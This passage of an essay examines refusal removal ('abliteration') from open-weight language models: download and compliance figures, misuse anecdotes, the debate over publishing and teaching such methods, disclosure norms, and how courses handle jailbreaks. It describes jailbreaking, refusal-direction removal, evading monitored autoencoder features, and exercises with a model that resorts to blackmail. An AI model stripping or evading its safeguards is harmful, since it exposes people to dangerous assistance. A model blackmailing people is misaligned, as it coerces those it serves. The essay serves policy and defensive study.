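Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models. For comparison, one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba had 38.4 million at the time. Uncensored models made up less than half a percent of everything on Hugging Face. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users, because the site doesn't publish figures per person and someone who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again each time. The total could also be too low, because almost 10% of the models had no download figures and copies that people share elsewhere aren't counted.

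Sokhansanj tested 20 of these modified models on 50 unsafe requests. On average they complied with 80%, compared with 19% for a handful of unmodified models. Removing safeguards therefore makes a large difference, but unmodified models already comply with some unsafe requests, and many models labelled uncensored still refuse some. Compliance is also weak evidence that an answer is correct or useful to a criminal.

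Software built on these models is closer to actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37%. Most of the projects seem small, with an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a like. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the automated removal program appeared and around the time models became easier to download and run. Developers seem to have responded more to that ease of use than to the supply of uncensored models.

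The evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a program that removes models' refusals to someone planning scam calls. Both accounts are about intentions, and neither shows that an attack succeeded because a model had stopped refusing. A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal, says there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how even the leading models respond to would-be terrorists.

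The record for image models is much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* states in a November update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Since harm from altered open models can be this widespread and well documented, the lack of similar evidence for text models is mildly reassuring. However, investigators can find traces of harmful images more easily than of a private conversation on someone's laptop.

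Modified models also have legitimate uses. Security testers need models that will imitate an attacker, and a refusal during an authorised test is a fault. Samuel Hunter of NCITE suggests that police could use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks. According to SC Media, some security companies find abliterated models valuable for this sort of work, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. If fine-tuning works just as well for some professionals, part of the benefit would have existed without the paper.

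*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best test of whether AI help gives people dangerous abilities, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on practical skill, and a chatbot's explanation seems to be a poor substitute for it.

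That result should lower estimates of how much an uncensored model helps an untrained person, at least in biology. The estimates shouldn't fall to zero, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The result also has little bearing on scam calls or malicious code, where the text a model writes may be most of what the criminal needs.

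### More people, much the same capability

The team correctly predicted that abliteration would not let anyone do anything previously impossible, but they underestimated how many people would use it. A method that is no more powerful than the alternatives can still spread much further if it is easier, and a risk assessment will miss this if it covers only what a determined attacker could already do.

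How much the spread matters depends on who the additional people are. Determined people could already fine-tune a model or find one that somebody else had fine-tuned. An easier method mainly adds people with less skill or a weaker motive, including hobbyists who resent being refused but don't want to hurt anyone. A refusal might have stopped some of the others. Hunter told NPR that he worries less about the information these models give than about how they encourage users, and he imagines a cheerful chatbot leading an isolated person further towards violence. People like that may lack the skill to do the worst kinds of damage, but they are also the people an ordinary refusal is most likely to stop.

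Nanda's argument that one supplier is enough for everybody still has some force. Once a capable model is available without its refusals, the thousandth modified version adds little for someone who only wants answers, so a tenfold rise in the number of models raises the risk by much less than tenfold. But the argument depends on somebody removing the refusals each time a better model comes out. Automation makes that close to certain, and probably shortens the time between a model's release and an uncensored version. That could matter more as open models become more capable.

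On this evidence, the paper has probably added a little to the risk from text models so far, and more than its authors expected. The estimate is uncertain because the harm is hard to observe and nobody knows how soon another group would have published something similar.

In 2024 the paper made the fiddly job of removing a model's refusals easier. A lecture on refusal directions in late 2026 would not help a student get an uncensored model any faster, because the student can already open one in a browser. Working removal code would still make the job easier if it handled a model that the public programs do not.

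## The argument over publishing and teaching such methods

Interpretability researchers argued about whether to publish their work before anyone had used their methods to remove a model's refusals. In 2022 and 2023, their main worry was that understanding models better would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. People still borrow positions from that debate when discussing refusal research, but some don't fit the new problem.

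### The earlier worry: more capable models

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, and a co-author considered whether interpretability research should be published. They concluded that there is no general answer, because it depends on how much a finding helps with alignment (getting models to behave as intended) compared with how much it helps make models more capable. They recommended showing the riskier findings to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

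They admitted that this comparison is often hard to make in advance. They also suspected that a tool good enough to make models safe would be good enough to improve them, in which case the field had done no harm only because its tools did not yet work very well. And they expected a handful of publishing decisions to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about the next major one. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* is a fair example. In a later comment on the paper, Nanda writes that he hadn't thought it was a big deal. This supports their warning, but it also suggests that researchers can't reliably tell which of their decisions are important.

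Nanda, one of the people they consulted in 2023, thought most of this weighing was unproductive. He argued that indirect effects are too hard to trace, and that research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. He wanted a large field that included academics who were excited about capabilities, and he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard for it. He thought newcomers in particular worried far too much, because an unsupervised first project was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

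Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted more secrecy eventually. He guessed that the field was not close to any insight that would greatly improve AI, and that making its research private would slow its growth. But he expected successful interpretability research to produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and thought researchers would need to start keeping their work private before that happened. He proposed a network of researchers across organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

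The main difficulty with this proposal is that nobody has explained how to run such a network. When a reader asked another supporter of secrecy how a trusted circle could extend beyond one organisation, the supporter could only suggest keeping work inside a single research group, and had no answer for independent researchers. Another participant objected that interpretability advances through tools as well as insights. Software libraries improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, and a closed group would lose most of that.

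Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, also wanted researchers to contain their most powerful insights. They compared this to keeping smallpox samples in a few secure laboratories for research. The comparison is weak, because anyone with an open-weight model and enough skill can rediscover a result that someone else has withheld. Their leading example of a dangerous insight was a DeepMind finding about how model size should grow with computing power. This example is not very convincing either, because the finding came from training many models of different sizes and did not require looking inside them.

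### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, had earlier made a more optimistic argument, also with a comparison from biology. In gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to learn how to defend against it. Hobbhahn objects that they then certainly have a dangerous virus and only possibly have a vaccine, and that an attacker could modify the virus to escape the vaccine anyway. A broad-spectrum vaccine works against a whole family of viruses, and nobody has to create a new one to develop it. (He isn't a biosecurity researcher, and warns that his account of the field probably lacks nuance.)

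Hobbhahn thinks interpretability mostly favours defenders. If a tool reveals that a model is dangerous, its developers can act at once, for example by switching it off, while someone who wants to make the model more capable still has to work out how. Researchers can also use the tools on small models and during training, before deployment. He also argues that alignment more or less requires a detailed understanding of models, whereas companies can improve capabilities by trial and error. But he expects general methods to favour defenders more clearly than a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon, which might hardly favour them at all.

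One commenter doubted that most of these advantages would last, because a highly capable AI would probably have read about any tool researchers had posted online and might know how to fool it. The commenter wanted researchers to keep such tools off the internet.

### How misuse changed the question

Removing a model's refusals leaves its capabilities unchanged or slightly reduced, but lets users get answers that the model would previously have refused to give. In 2023 Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without also improving anyone's understanding of models. The refusal result passes that test easily, because it is no use to a company that wants a more capable model.

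His advice to newcomers doesn't apply here either. Beginners are very unlikely to advance the frontier of AI, but they may well be able to repeat a cheap, published method for removing refusals.

Concern about misuse also changes who a finding should be kept from. The earlier worry about capabilities was a reason to keep findings from the companies building the most powerful models. If the worry is misuse, those companies should hear first, because they may be able to repair the safeguard, and the general public should wait. Sharing a result within a closed circle then resembles how security researchers report a software flaw to its maker.

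By Hobbhahn's criteria, refusal removal is closer to gain-of-function research than to a vaccine. Arditi and colleagues had a working attack as soon as they finished. More than two years later, most of the published defences against it look unreliable, and attackers have already adapted their methods. Probes are more like the vaccine, since one probe can flag many kinds of harmful request and nobody has to break a model to build it. The analogy has limits, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals, whereas a laboratory that enhances a virus may create something new.

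*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, gives further examples of dual use. Methods for correcting the facts stored in a model can insert misinformation just as easily. If attackers find out which sparse autoencoder features a company monitors, they may be able to write inputs that don't activate them. The survey recommends that researchers weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes withhold them. It also warns against using this as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general. That seems right, but it leaves researchers relying on the same case-by-case judgement that Hobbhahn and his co-author recommended in 2023, which has since proved fallible.

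### The case for openness

Defenders need to know how an attack works. Xie, Abu Shairah, Truong and their colleagues all designed defences specifically against abliteration, which they could hardly have done if Arditi's team had kept it secret. One of Nanda's favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. People who decide whether to release a powerful model also need to know how weak its safeguards are, which was one of the Arditi team's reasons for publishing.

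Openness also brings in new people. During the 2023 debate, an academic at the University of Melbourne argued that alignment research would not speed up much unless it recruited existing researchers and their students. Some recruits would be drawn to dual-use topics that seemed interesting or prestigious. The academic still counted this as progress, since the same people would otherwise be publishing work on capabilities.

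These arguments support publishing the finding more than they support publishing a tool. People can learn that refusals are fragile from a description and results, as members of Congress did from a demonstration. A developer who needs the details can get them privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) strongly favour transparency but make a similar distinction in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They want policymakers to know which jailbreaks exist, and the public to know once it is safe, but they would not post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer had fixed it.

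Other researchers can't easily check a result without the code. One partial solution is to show the code to reviewers in confidence.

### The case for restraint

The main evidence for restraint is how widely abliteration spread after other people made it easy. If ease of use drives the spread, researchers can reduce that spread by leaving whatever makes a method easy out of what they publish, even when they can't keep the idea secret.

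However, withholding code can become a substitute for other precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their source code or prompts, and half withheld them. The review found no other concrete countermeasure in the papers that withheld, and only 26% of those papers offered even generic advice to defenders, a lower share than among the papers that released. Peer-reviewed papers released something less often than preprints did (40% against 68%), which may mean that reviewers encourage caution or that cautious researchers are more likely to submit to peer-reviewed venues. These papers are about hacking rather than interpretability, but researchers who withhold removal code could just as easily feel they have done enough.

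Withholding code also works only until somebody else writes it. For abliteration, that took other people some effort. How much it would take now depends partly on how good AI coding agents have become.

### Whose rules does a refusal enforce?

Some people don't accept that removing refusals is a harm. One reader of Arditi and colleagues' original post was disappointed that safety researchers took the language of "harm" seriously. The reader argued that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or is at most misaligned with a company's censorship policy. On this view, a refusal serves the company against the user.

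Nanda agreed with part of this. He thought a lot of corporate censorship was "dumb" and didn't care whether GPT-4 used naughty words. But he expected that models would eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, and he wanted models that companies offered as a service to be as hard to jailbreak as possible by then.

Both can be right, because companies use the same training to block a rude joke and a plan for an attack. The objection is a good reason to dispute which requests a company blocks, but a weaker reason to distribute a general method for removing refusals, because it also removes the ones nearly everyone would want to keep.

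A related objection is that if the riskiest results circulate only among trusted organisations, large AI companies will probably be among them, and outsiders will have to take their word for how well the safeguards work. Sharkey and colleagues note that private companies strongly influence interpretability research, and that it could come to serve their interests at the expense of safety. A company can also mislead people by being open about only some things.

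Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide some evidence that this is a real problem. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already fixed. The companies also grade the severity of each report themselves, using unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play it down. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so the two are speaking partly from experience.

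The usual answer to the power objection is to propose an independent body that receives reports and can hold companies to a deadline. That would deal with secrecy without requiring anyone to publish a working attack.

### From a paper to a course

Most of the arguments above are about new findings, which courses rarely contain. An instructor therefore can't do much harm by revealing a secret, or claim the benefit of warning the world about a weakness. A course does add an explanation that beginners can follow, practice at making the method work, and usually code that runs.

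What teaching adds to a paper matters more for misuse than it did for capabilities. Nanda thinks tutorials helped abliteration spread, and a tutorial is a small course. A paper is written for readers who already know the field, while a good instructor anticipates what will go wrong, supplies the missing background and helps students who get stuck. As a result, someone who couldn't have used the paper may be able to use the course notebook.

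According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. This is evidence that teaching can spread the skill to people who would not learn it on their own. We can infer little from it about university students, most of whom have no use for the skill, and the group was evidently able to train its members without a university course.

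Instructors have an advantage over people who publish papers because they know who is in the room. They can set conditions, notice odd requests and give some material only to students who need it for a project. They lose this advantage when the course is online and open to everyone. Hobbhahn and his co-author pointed out that a popular social media thread can bring a specialist blog post to a far larger audience, and the same could happen to a public notebook. A notebook that anyone can download should therefore be treated as a publication when assessing risk, and it may be more useful to an attacker than the original paper.

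Instructors can also reconsider an exercise each year, whereas researchers can't take back a method once they have published it. But dropping an exercise doesn't remove it from the laptops of students who have already done it.

### Existing norms

Researchers have three kinds of norm to draw on, and they developed all of them for papers, models or software.

**Staged release** makes access depend on the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes this for open-weight models, which developers would release only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. No common standard exists, so one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a project that measures how deep a model's refusals of biological requests go, applies the idea to research material. Its licence prohibits harmful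 use, and users must sign an attestation before they see the most sensitive content. The project also recommends that anyone who finds an internal feature that could be used to disable refusals should tell the developer before publishing. This recommendation comes about as close as any of these norms to addressing Arditi and colleagues' situation.

In software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. Researchers who find flaws in AI models often have nobody to report them to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI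 about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Some channels for reporting flaws have improved. In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to the model over such a jailbreak days after its launch. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 49 experts from 32 organisations built FLARE-AI, a shared reporting tool. It can pass reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software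 flaws since 1988. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

Two British agencies broadly welcomed the companies' bounty programmes in September 2025 but left open how public such programmes should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

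Disclosure of this kind suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones. Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Telling the developer may still improve the next model. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that if a language model helped one person find a software flaw, researchers should assume that everyone else can find it too. If so, keeping a flaw quiet for a few months protects fewer people than it used to.

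NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and expects safeguards on any released model that carries a high risk of misuse. Penalties include revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions. But ethics reviewers mostly see papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged, and NeurIPS (2026) states in its call for volunteers that the ordinary reviews alone decide acceptance.

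The conference's checklist can also miss risky methods, because its question about safeguards concerns data and models. *ScopeSAE* (2026), an interpretability paper, answers "not applicable" because it releases only research code. That answer is reasonable there, but a team releasing code to remove refusals could give it too. The team would still have to consider potential misuse under the general code of ethics.

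USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, had stricter rules for 2026. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) listed jailbreaks among the conference's topics and required every paper to include an ethics appendix. By default, authors had to identify everyone their research might affect and explain why they decided to publish. They also had to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, unless they had a convincing reason to wait. The guidelines acknowledge that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

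For 2027 the appendix is only "strongly encouraged", according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors who withhold code must still explain why. The conference accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason and asks authors to show reviewers the code in confidence where possible.

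None of these norms covers a lecture, a notebook or a problem set. They apply to a class only in particular circumstances.

| Norm | When it would apply to a class |
|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues' proposal for staged release | The class releases a model of its own |
| *BioRefusalAudit* licence and attestation | The instructor uses the project's materials |
| Company disclosure programmes | A student finds a new jailbreak that falls within a programme's scope |
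| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | A student finds a new flaw, especially one that affects several companies |
| NeurIPS code of ethics | A student submits a project to the conference |
| USENIX Security guidelines | A student submits a project, or the instructor submits a paper about the course |

An instructor who repeats a well-known demonstration of refusal removal therefore falls outside all of them. The 2026 USENIX guidelines do include the principle, which would be useful here, that authors can't justify a procedure just by citing earlier work that used it. The same procedure may have fewer benefits now, because people have already learned what they could from the earlier work. Arditi and colleagues could argue that their demonstration showed something new about open models. An instructor repeating it in 2026 needs a different justification, presumably that students learn something from removing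 refusals themselves that they couldn't learn another way.

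## What existing courses teach and what they leave out

Courses on interpretability and AI security handle refusals in very different ways. One of the best-known interpretability programmes teaches steering with antonyms, and none of its exercise sets has refusal in its title. A public guide from the University of Chicago covers refusal removal. Instructors rarely explain publicly how they decided what to include, so outsiders mostly have to guess from syllabuses and exercises.

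### Teaching steering with harmless behaviour

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that prepares people for technical work in AI safety. In its steering exercises, students use word pairs such as "hot" and "cold" to extract a direction for the task of giving a word's opposite, then use that direction to steer a model. The model's outputs throughout these exercises are harmless.

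*New ARENA material*, an announcement from early 2026, describes ARENA's probe exercises. Students reproduce a finding that a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, then move on to probes that detect deception.

But ARENA does cover other bad behaviour. The same announcement describes exercises on small models trained to show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Students also study a model that resorts to blackmail, steer a model away from its usual assistant persona, and reproduce an experiment that draws a chatbot into feeding a user's psychosis. An instructor who wanted to keep all harmful completions out of the classroom would probably have dropped some of these exercises too, so the absence of refusal needs another explanation.

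*Week 2*, a steering lesson from Northeastern University's interpretability course, uses humour as its example concept. Students search a public database for sparse autoencoder features linked to jokes and puns. They turn a feature up or down while the model answers questions such as "What's a banana?", and discuss whether the answers become funnier. Each student then chooses a concept, such as legal reasoning, and tries to strengthen and suppress it.

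The assignment sets no limit on that choice and includes advice to try another concept if the first responds poorly to steering. Refusal responds very well, so an ambitious student could easily choose it. The lesson's example of a concept is the contrast between a model that explains how to bake cookies and one that refuses to. A harmless default therefore won't keep students from working on refusal unless the instructor also limits which concepts they can substitute.

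### Courses in which students attack safeguards

XLab, the Chicago group, wrote its AI Security Guide for students and early-career researchers. Each page explains a paper, often with a notebook for reproducing the main result. One section covers prompt-based jailbreaks and defences against them. Another, on tampering with models, covers the risks of open weights, removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning attacks, and tamper-resistant safeguards.

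XLab chose papers for their relevance to existential risk and their usefulness in teaching. It considers a paper relevant if it exposes or addresses a weakness that could seriously threaten humanity, typically because someone could exploit it to cause a catastrophe. Arditi and colleagues' paper scored highly on relevance. That is a good reason for researchers to know about the result, but it is also the main reason to be careful about teaching people to reproduce it. XLab does not discuss the need for such care in its announcement.

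One reason the announcement gives for the guide is that an influential jailbreak paper had thousands of citations but no good tutorial, so students had trouble knowing where to start. That presumably slowed down people with worse motives too. In XLab's favour, the guide teaches defences alongside attacks, and one exercise has students work out why a defence failed. The guide also explains how developers can avoid accidentally undoing a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

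Anderson's *CS 333* (2025) at Wellesley, an undergraduate college, may move from interpretability to jailbreaking faster than any other course. It defines the logit lens, activation patching and steering in one sentence each, for students finishing a course on natural language processing. The class then uses interpretability methods to make a model reveal information it was fine-tuned to withhold, to demonstrate that alignment is fragile.

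A reviewer who saw only Anderson's slides could not tell whether the model was protecting a harmless secret or a dangerous answer. If it was a harmless secret, the demonstration would be close to a stand-in exercise, because students would see a safeguard fail without getting anything they could misuse. If it was a dangerous answer, the demonstration would be the kind of exercise this debate is about.

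Barak's (2025) graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, *CS 2881R*, teaches jailbreaks and interpretability separately. It covers jailbreaks in the third week, with guest lecturers from Anthropic. In the accompanying experiment, a "red team" of students builds a set of jailbreaks and a "blue team" examines how a model responds to them when it does more or less reasoning. Interpretability comes seven weeks later, so students attack models through prompts and learn about activations at different times, although the schedule lists the interpretability week's experiment only as "to be determined".

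Students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* also ran attacks themselves (Wang, 2025). They coded an attack on an image classifier in one class and tried to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's own chatbot, in the next. The course doesn't cover refusal directions, probably because it has no lecture on interpretability.

The AI Security Bootcamp planned to teach abliteration in a week-long programme in Singapore in April 2026, on the same day as jailbreaks and probes that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. The programme had room for only 10 to 12 people and was mainly for experienced security professionals, whereas XLab's material on refusal removal is open to anyone online.

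### Targets built to be attacked

People who teach computer security have had a similar argument for much longer. *Course Material Selection Rubric for Creating Network Security Courses* (2009) reviews writing on whether universities should teach hacking, and calls the ethics of doing so a slippery slope. It suggests that instructors tie attacks closely to ethics and defence, which strengthens the teaching and reassures people who worry about it. The review also found that the decision to teach hacking seems to depend partly on the instructor and the setting.

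Security instructors often have students attack targets built for that purpose. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students break into deliberately vulnerable AI applications. In one exercise, an AI agent reads a document about a Pokémon and carries out a command hidden in it. The command only loads the university's home page, so students see a real attack succeed without any damage. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* describes a similar game, in which players attack an application with malicious prompts and then repair it. More than 10,000 developers have used it.

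The Portland course includes some potentially harmful material. Students give a language model samples of malicious code, including ransomware, to see how well it summarises them, and they practise jailbreaking in exercises written for the course. Feng and Baker-Robinson give a purely educational reason for setting tasks with known answers. Language models often give plausible wrong answers, so students need to be able to check them.

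Having students practise on a vulnerable application is a less complete safeguard in interpretability than in ordinary security. Someone who has learned to break into a practice application still has to find a flaw in each real one. Abliteration, however, works on most ordinary open-weight models, so a student who has practised it on a toy model may have much less left to learn before using it on a capable one. The Pokémon exercise is protected by its harmless result, which an interpretability course can copy more easily than the vulnerable target.

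It also matters whether students have permission to attack a system. The AI Security Bootcamp told applicants to its first programme, held in London in 2025, that their final projects could involve replicating a major cyberattack in a controlled environment or trying to break into systems with explicit permission. Wang's schedule doesn't mention permission to attack TritonGPT, although the university may well have given it. A hosted chatbot is at least a safer target than an open-weight model, because a student who jailbreaks it doesn't get a modified model to share.

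### Who gets in

ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places on the programme it ran in January and February 2026. It advertised mainly through AI safety channels and selected participants using a coding test and interviews. Besides technical ability, the organisers looked for people likely to work on AI safety rather than general AI development, since the skills the course teaches are useful for both. That criterion addresses the older worry about making models more capable. It may also keep out people who want to misuse the material, but ARENA doesn't present it that way.

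At Harvard, 274 people filled in a form to express interest, and the course ended up with about 70 students. Staff chose them by background, interest and their work on an entry assignment, which was to replicate a result on emergent misalignment. Applicants therefore worked on making a model misbehave before staff had decided whether to admit them. Barak's first experiment in the course did the reverse, training a model on the outputs of one with a "good persona". As an entry assignment, that experiment might have tested many of the same skills.

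Applicants to the Singapore bootcamp submitted a form and a short work exercise, then had a 30-minute interview. The organisers prioritised people interested in frontier AI risk or in defending against sophisticated attackers.

These published procedures all test for skill, and none lists a background check. Testing for skill makes sense for a demanding course but does little to prevent misuse, because skilled people least need a course to remove a model's refusals. Interviewers can ask about motives, but applicants can lie. Still, few people with bad intentions would go through a coding test, an interview and a month in London to learn something they could find online.

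### What anyone can download

ARENA selects the people it teaches, but anyone can use its exercises. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, found the full set of notebooks online with solutions, and learners can run them in a browser without installing anything. By August 2026 other users had made 777 copies of the collection on GitHub, so ARENA could no longer fully withdraw an exercise.

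Having an instructor still seems to save even capable students a good deal of time. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 3.2 weeks on their own to learn what they covered in the one-week interpretability unit, though these are guesses by people who enjoyed the programme. XLab also gives the public some of this help through an open Slack channel, where anyone stuck on one of its exercises can ask for assistance.

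AI assistants have made published exercises less important. *New ARENA material* encourages more learners to use these assistants, and explains why notebooks are still useful when learners could give a paper to a coding agent. The benefits include tested code, a sensible order of steps, and exercises that show how experiments go wrong. In one exercise, students work out why a steering experiment failed. Kaieda worked through the material with a coding agent and used the agent to run experiments beyond the exercises. A determined student could probably reconstruct a missing refusal exercise the same way, though without the tested code and guidance.

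The university courses are open too, to varying degrees. Wang and Anderson put slides online. Barak planned to publish lecture recordings unless a guest speaker objected, and the course published students' papers and posters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends sometimes withholding detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and its publicly released notebooks reproduce key findings from the methods it surveys.

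Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closest to withholding a curriculum. It ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB twice in 2022, and people who want the materials have to request access. Redwood gives no reason, but concern about jailbreaks is unlikely to be the explanation, because the course taught general machine learning skills and ended almost two years before Arditi and colleagues described their result.

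### Ethics notes and missing explanations

XLab's guide has a note on ethics in its opening section. The announcement mentions the note next to the instructions for running the code but doesn't describe its contents. The other courses' public pages don't seem to have a similar note.

Some of those pages include other disclosures. Barak tells students that he also works for OpenAI and invites them to raise any concerns. Wang thanks a company for giving students access to its fine-tuning service and says that sponsorship doesn't affect grading or content. Neither page has a similar statement about what students may do with a successful jailbreak. Instructors may think to mention conflicts of interest because universities have long had rules about them. They may also warn students in class about jailbreaks, and those warnings wouldn't appear online.

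No course appears to have publicly explained a decision to withhold removal code or harmful completions. Little is documented about what courses do, and a topic's absence from a syllabus doesn't prove that anyone deliberately left it out. ARENA may omit refusal because a week is short or because its staff preferred other papers. They may also have considered it a subject for others to teach. XLab wrote its guide partly because it thought AI security needed different skills from the interpretability that ARENA already taught.

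Nobody can say how often instructors deliberately leave material out. The courses that are easiest to study are the ones that publish the most, and an instructor who worries about misuse would probably put less online. The practice could be fairly common and still leave very little evidence.

Research on older security courses hasn't established which teaching approach works best either. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) cites a finding that research on cybersecurity education has concentrated on content and tools and has rarely evaluated teaching approaches rigorously.

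### How the courses compare

The table covers what each course has made public, so an empty-looking entry may only mean that the instructor handled the matter in person.

| Course | Audience and admission | Attacks on safeguards | Target | Public material | Ethics note or stated reason for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Future AI safety researchers; coding test and interview | No set on removing refusals, but some on misbehaving models | Antonyms, true and false statements, personas | All exercises and solutions | None found |
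| Northeastern | University students | None in the steering lesson | Humour, then a concept each student chooses | Lesson and exercises | None found |
| XLab | Students and early-career researchers; open to all | Run, including refusal removal as a topic | Image models and language models | Guide and notebooks | Ethics note; no omissions explained |
| Barak, Harvard | Mostly graduate students; entry assignment | Run, through prompts | Language models | Syllabus, lectures and student work | Conflict-of-interest note only |
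| Anderson, Wellesley | Undergraduates | Demonstrated in class | A model fine-tuned to keep something back | Slides | None found |
| Wang, UC San Diego | University students | Run, through prompts | The university's chatbot | Schedule and slides | Sponsorship note only |
| AI Security Bootcamp | Security professionals in 2026; work exercise and interview | Hands-on course, with abliteration as a topic | Controlled or authorised systems for the 2025 projects | Outline | Permission required for the 2025 projects |
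| Feng and Baker-Robinson, Portland State | University students | Run | Deliberately vulnerable applications | Description of the curriculum | Known answers let students check results |

Courses with riskier content are not consistently more selective. ARENA had about 12 applicants for every place and has no exercise set on removing a model's refusals, while XLab covers the subject and admits everyone. Only the AI Security Bootcamp taught refusal removal to a small, selected group, and its organisers seem to have chosen people more for their experience and interests than for their trustworthiness.

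Most of the courses that cover attacks have students carry them out rather than only read about them. The safest exercises mostly have ordinary teaching advantages, so an instructor could prefer them without being worried about misuse. Antonyms and jokes make it easy to see whether steering has worked, and a known answer makes a result easy to check.

ARENA also gives some evidence that a course can teach interpretability well without refusal removal. The topics listed for its January 2026 interpretability week don't include refusal, and participants' average confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 over the programme. However, participants rated themselves, and nobody compared their ratings with those of a similar class that did study refusal.

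## Designing exercises that teach the science without removing refusals

An instructor can keep most of the science and leave out refusal removal by making five decisions in order:

1. Write down what students should be able to do afterwards.
2. Find the least hazardous operation that teaches it.
3. Choose a behaviour to study.
4. Decide what students run themselves.
5. Decide which results they see only as published totals.

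Choosing the learning goal before the experiment matters because an instructor who starts from a famous result will probably keep its experiment and add precautions around it. "Students understand how refusal works" is a poor goal, since almost any exercise could serve it, including one that removes refusals from a model. A better goal is "Students can explain why an accurate probe doesn't show what causes a behaviour", which requires only reading activations and can be taught with any behaviour.

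To learn how to test whether a direction controls a behaviour, students need to intervene on a model, but the intervention can be temporary and the behaviour harmless. A harmless substitute doesn't fully work when the goal is for students to judge how fragile the safeguards on open models are, because that goal is specifically about refusal. Students can meet it using published aggregate results, since the skill they are learning is how to judge evidence.

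A few goals require students to carry out the attack. Someone learning to train models that withstand abliteration may have to simulate it, as Xie and colleagues did. That work suits a supervised research project better than a problem set.

### A probe for cooking and astronomy

Suppose students want to use a model's activations to distinguish cooking texts from astronomy texts. A real model computes thousands of numbers for each fragment of text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the average activations are (5, 3) for the cooking texts and (1, 0) for the astronomy texts.

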